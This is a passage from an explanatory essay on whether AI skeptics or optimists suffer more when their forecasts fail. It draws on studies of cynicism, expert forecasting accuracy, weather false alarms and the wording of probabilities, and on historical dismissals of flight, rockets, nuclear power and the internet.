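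These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.25 means ability accounts for only about 6% of the differences in cynicism, so plenty of clever people are cynics. The correlations also varied by country. In Denmark the correlation between education and cynicism was −0.33, and in Russia, which had the weakest rule of law in the sample, it was −0.04. Able people seem to adjust their cynicism to where they live, while the least skilled seem about equally cynical everywhere. Singapore is an exception, with little corruption and almost no correlation between education and cynicism.

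The surveys don't show that AI skeptics are less able than other people, because they measured distrust of people in general, with questions such as whether others will take advantage of anyone who is not careful. Someone can trust their neighbors and still think that language models are about to stop improving. Distrust of particular companies may also be well founded, as cynicism is in a corrupt country.

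Among the reasons Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest for the illusion is that cynics' mistakes tend to go unnoticed. Someone who refuses to trust an honest stranger usually never finds out that they were wrong, and neither does anyone else, whereas someone who trusts a swindler does find out. A forecaster who says that AI will never pass some test loses that protection once a system passes it. Refusing to invest is safer, since a funder who turns down a promising project may never learn what it would have achieved.

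### Do generous judges see further?

In a study of circuses, Berg found evidence that harsh judges can be worse at forecasting. Circus professionals predicted how much audiences would like new acts, and a large sample of audience members then gave their opinions. Some were creators, who invent acts, and others were managers, who decide which acts reach the stage. Creators predicted the success of other creators' acts more accurately than managers did, especially when the acts were very novel. The managers did no better than people with no knowledge of the industry.

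The managers were also harsher than the creators, who liked the acts more on average when Berg asked for personal opinions. People who liked the acts more overall made more accurate predictions. Berg's explanation is that they notice value that others overlook. A follow-up experiment suggested that thinking up their own ideas helps people stay open to the novel ideas of others.

Creators rated their own acts too highly. This matters when applying the study to AI, because many prominent optimists are forecasting the success of technology they are building themselves. Researchers judging a rival laboratory's unusual idea would be a closer parallel to Berg's accurate creators.

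Berg treats the results only as a hint that the cruelty incentive distorts judgment. The managers may have been harsh for reasons unrelated to looking clever, and a link between liking ideas and judging them well does not show that generosity caused the accuracy. The task was also easier than forecasting AI because the professionals only had to predict how well audiences would receive existing acts, not when someone would invent a better one. A generous judge might quickly see a new method's promise and still expect it to succeed ten years too early.

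### A grim tone and a forecast of slow progress

Critics of AI often combine a harsh review, a cynical view of human motives and a forecast. They may say that today's chatbots are useless, that executives praise them only to raise money, and that the next versions will be no better. Amabile's experiments are relevant to the complaint about chatbots, and Stavrova and Ehlebracht's to the distrust of executives. If the harsh review and the cynicism make the speaker seem clever, listeners may also take the forecast more seriously. But the forecast doesn't follow from them. A reviewer can pan a product and expect its successor to be excellent, and someone may distrust the executives because they think the technology will become dangerous.

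The tone of an AI forecast and its direction can vary independently:

| Tone | Progress call | Stagnation call |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone. | AI will stop improving and its investors will be ruined. |
| Cheerful | AI will soon cure most diseases. | AI will stop improving and people will keep their jobs. |

If audiences admire pessimism, a warning that AI progress will lead to catastrophe should impress them as much as a prediction that it will stall and ruin investors. Someone who calmly expects AI to level off and leave everyone's job intact would gain nothing from this preference. It would encourage gloomy forecasts of both kinds, and could help explain why people keep predicting stagnation only if those predictions tend to be gloomier than predictions of progress. Researchers could check this by collecting a sample of each and having people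 rate the tone without regard to the forecast.

Audiences might instead admire people who refuse to believe large claims. Cheerful and grim skeptics would then both gain, while someone warning of catastrophe would sound credulous despite the frightening message. The judgments of Amabile's students can't show whether they admired pessimism or doubt, because a harsh book review is both unpleasant in tone and unimpressed by its subject. Stavrova and Ehlebracht's cynics also combine a dark view with a refusal to be fooled.

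Neither Amabile, nor Stavrova and Ehlebracht, nor Kim and Goodman asked anyone to judge a forecaster. An experiment could do so by giving each participant one of the four statements in the table, expanded to a few paragraphs, with the same fictional author, amount of evidence and degree of confidence. Participants would rate the author's intelligence and likeability and say whether they would read more of the author's work. If doubt impresses people, the two forecasts of stagnation should get higher intelligence ratings, whatever their tone. If grimness impresses them, the catastrophist should score as well as the skeptic who expects ruin.

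The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with readers who expect rapid progress and readers who expect a stall, since Kim and Goodman's results depended so much on what people expected. They would also have to ask about more than intelligence, because Amabile's students disliked the reviewer they thought brilliant, and Stavrova and Ehlebracht's participants rarely chose the cynic for tasks that required warmth. A newsletter writer may succeed with a reputation for being clever and unpleasant, but a researcher who needs collaborators probably can't.

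## Do commentators pay for being wrong, and does the direction of the error matter?

A failed forecast may make the forecaster look foolish, but only if somebody compares it with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years making such comparisons for 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

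### Famous experts

According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock offered the experts three possible outcomes for each question, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. The Journal of Accountancy reports 82,361 questions, but that figure probably refers to individual ratings, which would mean about 27,000 questions.

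According to Hamilton College's *Talking heads or a coin flip*, the experts did little better than simply assuming that recent trends would continue. The investment research site CXO Advisory reports that they were about as accurate as well-informed amateurs and more accurate than university students. They also overestimated change more than the amateurs did.

Whether that last finding is evidence against people who expect rapid AI progress depends on what counts as change. AI has improved for years, so a halt would itself be a change. But if the question is whether AI will gain a particular ability it now lacks, predicting no change means predicting that it won't.

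Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Louis Menand's summary of Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, which says that better-known and more frequently quoted experts were likely to make less reliable guesses. CXO Advisory adds that overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media. Tetlock thinks the media encourage overconfidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that for experts who want a lot of media attention, "the right strategy is not to be diffident".

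Tetlock borrowed an old distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but foxes did clearly better on average. Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern among economists.

Five students at Hamilton College, led by the public policy professor P. Gary Wyckoff, later scored a sample of the best-known American commentators and politicians. They covered 26 people between September 2007 and December 2008 (Hamilton College, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*). The students recorded 472 predictions from newspaper columns and the three major Sunday television news shows, according to an extract from their report posted by hmelman (2012) in *Are Talking Heads Blowing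 Hot Air?* They ranked each person with a score that took account of how many predictions were right, wrong or hedged (*How Accurate Is Your Pundit?*, 2011).

The blog post *talking heads* (2011) reports that nine of the 26 commentators predicted more accurately than a coin flip, two did significantly worse, and 14 were statistically no better than a coin. Those counts add up to 25, so one person is unaccounted for. The economist Paul Krugman came first and the columnist Cal Thomas last.

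These results are weaker than they sound. The average person in the sample made only 18 predictions and needed 14 correct to do better than coin flips by the usual statistical standard. Someone whose true accuracy was 70% would pass that test only about a third of the time. Coin flips are also a poor comparison when some predictions are much easier than others. Liberals did better than conservatives, but the period ended with a large Democratic victory, so anyone who habitually predicted Democratic success would have looked skilled.

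Neither study tracked a commentator's standing before and after an error. Tetlock's famous experts may have lost some esteem each time they were wrong and still been better known than their cautious colleagues. But both studies show that inaccurate forecasters can remain prominent, which would be hard to explain if audiences punished errors severely.

### Why few people check

Journalists need a quotation today, and by the time anyone can check the forecast, the story is old. After reading Tetlock's book, the *Fortune* columnist Colvin wrote in *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) that people in the media "have been irresponsible fools for reporting those forecasts". Many forecasts are also too vague to score. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Forecasters who appear to have been wrong can also say that the event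 almost happened or that it will happen eventually, and experts may misremember what they forecast.

Stating a probability makes a forecast less vague, but as Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains, a single event can refute the forecast only if that probability was 0% or 100%. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of becoming president, while the most overconfident had gone as high as 95% or 98%. Such forecasts are commonly graded by the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Clinton's defeat gives the first group a score of 0.49 and the second 0.90 to 0.96, but most voters probably remember only that the experts said she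 would win.

Checking also takes far more work than forecasting. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Luu spent more than 1,000 words rebutting this, showing among other things that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. He still expected readers to object that he hadn't answered the rest of the talk. Juho Snellman, whom Luu quotes, had tried to correct some of Zitron's errors in online comments, and people complained that his replies were too long. Zitron's forecast was about Meta's business rather than AI's abilities, but refuting a claim about abilities is no quicker.

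Some readers may not want commentators' forecasts checked. Luu thinks people cite Zitron so they can say somebody has looked at the numbers. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs typically belong to political movements or schools of thought. Their allies have a reason to defend them, and their opponents' criticism is easy to dismiss as partisan.

### A bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is probably the best-known modern pessimist whose forecasts failed. *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne, warned of mass famine and sold about three million copies, according to Particle.news' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93 as Debate Over His Population Predictions*. Luu reports that Ehrlich wrote in those years that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, and that he said in 1971 that if he were a gambler he would take even money that England would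 not exist in 2000.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, offered Paul Ehrlich a bet on the price of five metals. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). If the inflation-adjusted price of an imaginary $1,000 basket of these metals had risen by 1990, Simon would pay Ehrlich the increase. If it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon the difference.

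Ehrlich lost on all five metals and sent Simon $576.07. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* says the combined price fell by more than 40%, and the payment implies a fall of almost 58%.

The defeat did not end Ehrlich's career. In the same year, he won a MacArthur fellowship, shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honors in ecology, and published a sequel, *The Population Explosion*. Simon died in 1998 without a scientific prize of that rank. Ehrlich did not become more cautious either. In 2009, according to the Washington Examiner, he called *The Population Bomb* "much too optimistic". In 2015 he said his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". Luu had expected him to say his warnings had helped avert the disaster, and was surprised that he was still predicting it.

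Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, at 93, and assessments of him differed sharply. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) called him a giant in evolutionary and population biology. Reason called him a false prophet, and the Washington Examiner regretted that his legacy had outlived him. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* credited *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception more available, but said the Ehrlichs' work had also encouraged China's one-child policy and mass sterilization in India. Dorling noted that Ehrlich never expressed regret about this.

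Ehrlich seems to have lost little standing among ecologists and a good deal among free-market writers, many of whom had disliked his politics from the start. But ecologists also honored him for helping to found the study of how species evolve in response to one another, and a commentator known only for predicting famine might have fared much worse. His forecast also had respectable support. Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* recalls that Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to raise harvests, agreed with him that the new crops were only a temporary reprieve.

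The bet itself probably hurt his reputation more than one would expect from the amount he lost. Reason, the Washington Examiner, Dorling and Environmental History all retold it 36 years after he lost. The bet set a date and a criterion, and he paid when he lost, so nobody could say he was merely early.

Luu compares Ehrlich with Zitron and wonders whether there will be "50 more years of Zitron predicting the end of AI progress". The comparison fits in that Ehrlich was betting against human inventiveness. But he also predicted dramatic famines that did not happen, which makes him equally like someone who predicts that AI will soon cause a catastrophe. His career shows that a prominent scientist can survive being badly wrong, but it can't show whether AI skeptics or optimists suffer less damage to their reputations when they are wrong.

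### Storms that came and storms that did not

Weather forecasters make both kinds of error often enough for researchers to study the consequences. People who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore warnings, which researchers call the *cry wolf effect*.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested in a laboratory whether false alarms make people less likely to follow later advice. The 354 participants (InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*) read a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. Some also got advice from a computerized aid. According to PR Newswire's article of the same title, participants were less likely to follow the advice when the aid gave nine additional false alarms, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations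 to salt, or 68%, proved unnecessary. The effect was moderate.

False alarms can also have serious consequences outside the laboratory. Everyday Psych's *Weather People Psychology* repeats an example from LeClerc and Joslyn's paper. In 2014 the National Weather Service warned Atlanta of a snowstorm, but officials who remembered earlier false alarms kept schools and government offices open. About a million drivers then tried to leave the city at once, causing an 18-hour traffic jam.

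*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to study tornado warnings. People who thought the warnings less accurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action. The local record of actual warnings and tornadoes explained only part of people's views of accuracy, and their knowledge and demographics also mattered. The finding about trust concerns accuracy in general, so it doesn't show whether a false alarm or a missed tornado damages trust more.

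*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* comes closer to comparing the two errors, though it measures deaths and injuries rather than trust. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Giving people more time to prepare prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused. This suggests that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning of more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

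Other surveys give less reason to worry about false alarms. Residents of the southeastern United States overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, so they are unlikely to ignore warnings because they have kept track of the errors. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

Rain forecasts on television suggest the opposite imbalance, in which failing to predict rain harms the forecaster more than a false alarm does. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver describes a "wet bias", a habit of overstating the chance of rain. When the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time. Silver attributes this to viewers cursing the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treating unexpected sunshine as good luck. The bias is evidence of what broadcasters fear, but only indirect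 evidence of how viewers judge them.

The two cases are consistent if audiences punish whichever error harms them more. A false alarm about rain is a small nuisance because people only have to carry an umbrella. Sheltering from a tornado interrupts whatever people are doing, and they may stop doing it after several false alarms.

By the same reasoning, which errors about AI people resent would depend on how they acted on the forecast. A medical student who gave up radiology because of Hinton's forecast has good reason to resent a false alarm. If an employer ignored AI because a skeptic said it was about to stall, and then lost customers to a competitor, the employer has good reason to resent a miss. A newsletter reader who acted on neither forecast may not mind either error much.

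### "Unlikely" and "a 20% chance"

People judge a failed forecast partly by its wording. In a 2025 lecture (*EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*), the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen described an early demonstration. One forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and another says it is "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster meant a higher probability. But when he told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds thought the first forecaster was more right. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening and "not quite certain" to its not happening, a property Teigen calls *directionality*.

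The effect also appears with numerical forecasts. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, told 112 Americans about a football game between universities A and B, which B won. Some read that a student had given B a 30% chance of winning, and others that the student had given A a 70% chance. These forecasts are equivalent, with the same Brier score of 0.49, yet 21% of the first group called the forecast wrong, compared with 52% of the second. In a repetition with 75 people in Beijing, the difference in how many called the forecast wrong could have been due to chance, but participants again rated the forecast as more accurate when it gave the winner's probability.

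In the first experiment of *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how likely lava was to reach a certain distance, and then learned that it had gone further. The volcanologist lost more credibility after calling this "unlikely" than after giving it a "20% likelihood". A second experiment with 243 people, about a flood or a forest fire, had the same result and found no difference between "20%" and "10–30%". The wording had no clear effect on decisions to evacuate or buy insurance, so a forecaster may lose credibility and still influence what people do.

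These experiments included only forecasts that turned out badly. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also tested forecasts that turned out well. Participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, imagined following a financial advisor's forecast about whether a stock would rise substantially. An advisor who called a rise "unlikely" was less credible than one who gave it a 20% or 25% chance if the stock rose, but more credible if it fell. When advisors forecast that a rise was "likely", or had a 70% or 75% chance, they were equally credible whether they used words or numbers.

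A skeptic who thinks AI will probably not gain an ability by next year can expect to benefit from saying "unlikely" rather than giving a number, though they will suffer more if they are wrong. In the first experiment, "unlikely" did 0.96 standard deviations worse than "20%" when the event happened and 0.80 better when it didn't. An event with a true probability of 20% fails to happen four times out of five, so by a rough calculation "unlikely" would be the better choice on average. That would hold until the probability reached about 45%, or about 37% on the second experiment's figures.

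In Collins and Mandel's study, whether the advisor was right affected credibility more when the forecast gave a stock a high probability of rising than when it gave a low one, mainly because a low percentage left the advisor's recommendation unclear. The difference might mean that people judge failed optimism more harshly than failed pessimism, or it may simply be that losing money hurts more than failing to make it. Participants who followed a wrong optimistic forecast had bought a falling stock, while those who followed a wrong pessimistic one had only missed a gain.

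Results on wording also conflict. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, a study of 436 people, Jenkins and Harris (2018) compared phrases that pointed toward an event with phrases that pointed away from it. When a probable flood did not happen, an expert who had spoken of a "good chance" lost more credibility than one who had called it "not entirely definite". Part of that difference may have come from the probabilities the phrases implied, since in a pilot study "good chance" suggested 80% and "not entirely definite" 70%. When an improbable flood did happen, "doubtful" did no significantly greater harm to credibility than "small chance", although participants thought it less correct. In a later article of the same title, Jenkins and Harris (2020) conclude that experts seem less credible when their wording points away from what happened.

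Commentators may be safest saying that something "could" happen, rather than that it is "likely" or "unlikely". Teigen found that people use "can" and "possible" for extreme outcomes that are very unlikely. A founder who says AI "could" cure most diseases within ten years can hardly be proven wrong if it doesn't happen, but will seem to have been on the right track if it does. A skeptic who says progress "could" stop next year has the same protection.

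### From storm warnings to AI forecasts

An AI forecast may take years to resolve, and people may then disagree about whether a system really has the ability in question. A tornado warning, by contrast, proves right or wrong within hours, and most people agree on whether there was a tornado. The longer delay for AI forecasts gives both skeptics and optimists time to change the subject, and their audiences time to forget what they predicted.

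Weather forecasters also issue enough warnings for residents to get some idea of how often they are wrong, and LeClerc and Joslyn's participants received dozens of recommendations. If a commentator makes three checkable AI forecasts in five years, those are far too few to distinguish poor judgment from bad luck, and one conspicuous error or success may decide most people's opinion of the commentator.

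The wording experiments should apply better to AI commentators because they need only one forecast and one outcome. But their participants judged strangers, to whom they had no loyalty, on subjects such as an invented company's stock. People who already admire a skeptic or an optimist may overlook an unfortunate phrase, while opponents may repeat it for years.

Unlike people in a tornado's path, who have little choice about who issues the official warning, readers can choose their AI commentators. Those who lose faith in a newsletter can cancel it, so the remaining subscribers will seem forgiving even if the failed forecast drove many others away. Counting angry comments would then underestimate the damage, and the number of cancellations would be a better measure.

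A skeptic who announces every year that AI is about to hit a wall is also raising repeated alarms, and the cry wolf effect should make regular readers less likely to believe the next one. A skeptic who names a different ability each year as beyond AI's reach may avoid this, because each claim sounds new. A growing audience helps both skeptics, since people who subscribed after the last failed warning have never seen the writer be wrong.

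## What happened to people who dismissed technologies that later succeeded?

Most people who forecast AI progress are still in mid-career, so it is too early to say how much their mistakes will harm them. AI had early doubters, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but the doubters of older technologies are clearer cases. The airplane, the space rocket, nuclear power and the internet all plainly succeeded, and historians can see what happened to the people who dismissed them. People may mock a quotation for a century even if its author never lost a job, a prize or a colleague's respect.

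### Simon Newcomb and the flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was one of the most honored American scientists of his time. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), he avoided answering no outright because he expected critics to cite philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible. But he wrote that a machine able to carry even one person would require a new metal or a new force. He predicted that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

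On October 22, 1903, two weeks after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution failed, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *The Independent* that known materials, machinery and forces could not carry people long distances through the air. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so larger machines are harder to keep in the air. He thought the proof about as complete as "the demonstration of any physical fact" could be. He reprinted the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

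Newcomb's argument shows that enlarging a single design of flying machine must eventually fail, but not that it must fail before the machine can lift a person. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead, and Newcomb admitted that this was "quite true". The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared.

By 1908 Newcomb accepted that people could fly but denied that it would be of much use. He argued that airplanes could not compete with ships and trains, and that one man with a repeating rifle could disable a fleet of airships. Casey Newton complains that AI skeptics retreat from one limit to the next in a similar way, though Newcomb had already doubted the usefulness of flight in 1901. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in New Zealand's *Dominion* newspaper, took Newcomb's side, calling him "this famous scientist" and saying the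 experimenters were "generally falling out of their machines or weeping at their destruction".

Newcomb died in July 1909. The Navy buried him with military honors, and President Taft attended. As late as 1950, an international conference confirmed his astronomical constants as the standard. But people still mocked his forecast after his death. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that an authority "quoted the world over" had called machines like Atwood's absurd.

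Newcomb's mistake about flight may have hurt the Wrights more than it hurt him. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, most Americans doubted early reports of the brothers' flights partly because important scientists, including Newcomb, had explained why flight was impossible. The public trusted him about airplanes because of his reputation in astronomy, where he was usually right. Astronomers had no reason to think less of his astronomy because he was wrong about airplanes.

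### The *New York Times* and the Moon rocket

In January 1920 the press learned that the physicist Robert Goddard had described a rocket that might reach the Moon. Clark University, where Goddard taught, has collected the headlines, which include "Savant Invents Rocket Which Will Hit Moon" and, from the *New York Times*, "Hopes to Reach Moon With a Giant Rocket". By February newspapers were writing about a rocket to Mars, and people were volunteering as passengers.

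On January 13 the *Times* ran an unsigned item headed "A Severe Strain on Credulity". *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* shows that the writer considered the rocket "practicable" for exploring the upper atmosphere. But the writer objected that a rocket in empty space would have nothing to push against, and said Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". In fact a rocket moves by pushing its own exhaust backward, so it needs no air to push against.

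In a longer extract from the item on the blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008), the writer concedes that a rocket might reach the Moon if it gathered enough speed before leaving the atmosphere. People often misremember the item as a prediction that no rocket would get there. The writer was still wrong about physics and rude about Goddard.

Goddard avoided publicity after that, according to the radio scriptwriter Damond Benningfield, though he launched the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926. He died in 1945. On July 17, 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon, the *Times* announced that rockets do work in a vacuum and that it "regrets the error". Gizmodo has called this the greatest newspaper correction ever, so the mistake eventually won the paper some affection. The item was unsigned, so readers could not blame a particular writer.

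The newspapers that said Goddard would aim a rocket at Mars within weeks were at least as wrong as the skeptic, but none of them published a correction that became famous. In this case, people remembered only the skeptic's error.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on September 11, 1933. *The Times* of London reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

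*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, defends Rutherford's remark about nuclear energy as perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing nuclear reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and he said that they could not be expected to yield energy on average. He was right about proton beams, and was wrong only if he meant that no other method would work.

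Rutherford may also have played down atomic energy deliberately. Backreaction reports an argument by the historian John Jenkin that he did so to postpone the terrible weapon he foresaw. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* offers some support for this. During the First World War, Rutherford said he was not eager for anyone to learn how to release the energy in radium quickly while people still fought wars. By the 1930s he knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would release atomic energy on a large scale, but he knew of no way to produce one. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford understated his forecast for reasons unrelated to his reputation. The theory is hard to test, because a scientist who expected nothing from atomic power would have said much the same.

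Rutherford died in 1937, so he never had to answer for the remark. His former collaborator Frederick Soddy called him "the most outstanding personality of the age". The remark may have hastened the technology it dismissed. A reader of Backreaction, citing Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, recalls that it bothered the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London later in the year that Rutherford spoke.

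### Three forecasts about the internet

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had become famous for tracking down a hacker, a story he told in *The Cuckoo's Egg*. On February 27, 1995, *Newsweek* published his article "The Internet? Bah!" He wrote "Uh, sure" in response to the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. Amazon began selling books online within months of the article, as journalism professor W. Joseph Campbell notes in an article republished by Poynter (2015). In *Silicon Snake Oil*, also published in 1995, Stoll wrote that video-on-demand "will remain a dream".

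People were still laughing at Stoll's 1995 *Newsweek* article 15 years later, and most of the ridicule went to him rather than to the magazine that had chosen to publish it. Boing Boing (2010) summarized the article as an explanation of why "this Internet thing will never work". That exaggerates a little, since the article's subheading, reprinted by The Next Web (2010), said only that cyberspace "isn't, and will never be, nirvana". Stoll didn't make that defense when he replied on Boing Boing. He wrote that few of his mistakes had been as public as "my 1995 howler. Wrong? Yep." The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) reports that the magazine later marked up the article and called most of it "very, very, very wrong".

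Cliff Stoll kept his audience despite his failed 1995 forecast that the internet would be a fad. In 1999 he published *High-Tech Heretic*, another skeptical book, about computers in schools. In a 2006 TED talk, he called it "bizarre" to ask him about the future and recommended asking a kindergarten teacher instead, according to *The Internet will be a fad, claimed scientist in '95* (Bloom, 2012). Boing Boing mocked him in 2010 but praised him in *A profile of Cliff "Cuckoo's Egg" Stoll, a pioneering "hacker hunter"* (2019). The security conference SecretCon invited him to speak in 2026 as "the guy that started it all".

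Security specialists admire Stoll for catching a hacker, which he had done before he wrote about the internet's future.

Robert Metcalfe also had an earlier achievement, as co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers into a local network. In December 1995 he predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, and he promised to eat the column if he was wrong. At a web conference in 1997, he blended a copy with some liquid and ate it in front of an audience. He later received the National Medal of Technology and the 2022 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Like Ehrlich, Metcalfe had agreed to a date and a penalty and kept his word when he lost, but he turned the failure into a popular story about himself.

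Paul Krugman, the economist who later came first in the Hamilton College students' ranking, wrote in the magazine *Red Herring* in 1998 that the growth of the internet would slow drastically. He added that by about 2005 it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". When a reporter asked about this in 2013, Krugman said that he had meant to be provocative and claimed no special expertise in technology. By then he had been a *New York Times* columnist for 13 years and had won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics for work on trade and geography. Opponents of his politics still quote the fax machine line against him, often in arguments unrelated to technology.

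### Quotations that changed, and some that nobody said

Rutherford's remark quickly lost its context. Two days after his talk, the Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, but it left out the proton beams. It also said that scientists had split the atom into "at least eighty constituents", probably a muddled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements mentioned in *Nature*'s account of the talk, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, a page on a website about his life, warns that quotations from him "alter with time and country".

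Newcomb's wording also varies between versions. Today in Science History quotes his 1903 article as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. The book version says this is "not impossible". Either Newcomb became more cautious when he revised the essay, after the Wrights had flown, or someone copied it wrongly.

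Some of the best-known dismissals may never have been made. Charles Duell, who ran the United States Patent Office in 1899, supposedly said that everything that can be invented has been invented. There is no record that he said it, and in 1902 he predicted that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant. There is also no record that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. That story may come from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine and had received 18.

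Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, is a less clear case. Several people reported that he said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer that ran the household, including the lights and meals.

These stories suggest that people invent examples of eminent skeptics being wrong because they enjoy hearing them. Anyone who judges skeptics by a list of famous quotations may therefore be counting invented mistakes.

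### The missing skeptics

Even an accurate list of failed dismissals cannot show how often skeptics are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts dismiss 1,000 proposed inventions and 950 of them fail. A collection of embarrassing quotations will draw only on the other 50, and will make the experts look foolish although they were right 95% of the time. A commenter in *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana*, a MetaFilter discussion of Stoll's article, saw "a danger" in stories about people laughing at things that are now everywhere.

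Newcomb's essays also contain dismissals that turned out to be right, but nobody cites them. In the 1906 book he rejected a plan to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known substance could withstand the outside air pressure. Nobody has flown such a balloon since. In 1901 he recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. The scientists who called the idea absurd "were held up to ridicule by ardent spirits", he wrote. The explosions did not produce rain on demand, and few people now could name any of those scientists. Newcomb was complaining about the treatment of skeptics like himself, so he may have exaggerated the ridicule.

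The list is just as unreliable as evidence of how a wrong dismissal affects someone's reputation. People repeat a foolish remark by Rutherford because he was famous. If a junior engineer scoffed at airplanes in 1903 and lost a promotion over it in 1910, nobody had any reason to preserve the remark. Famous speakers probably attract more ridicule than obscure ones, but they also have achievements, posts and friends to protect them. Their careers, like Ehrlich's, show that people can keep their colleagues' respect after a spectacular mistake, but not how often they lose it.

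A fairer study would start with forecasts rather than famous failures. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet lists Stoll's by date and topic, with a short biography. Researchers could draw skeptical and enthusiastic predictions from such a database, judge which had failed, and compare the forecasters' later careers. They would also need to search elsewhere for people too obscure to be included. Some enthusiasts would be harder to trace. Stoll's article mentions unnamed "visionaries" who expected digital networks to make government more democratic, and readers who mock the article rarely ask who they were.

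## What did early AI researchers pay for predicting too much?

Newcomb and Stoll doubted technologies that other people were building, whereas the founders of AI predicted too much for a technology they were building themselves. Several of the founders still received the highest honors in their professions. Meanwhile, whole lines of research lost their funding, and people who had made no such predictions lost their grants.

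### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

Herbert Simon made his chess forecast in a banquet talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess title, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one person who knew a good deal about chess recalls reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that catalogs failed forecasts, the best chess programs of 1968 still played well below master level.

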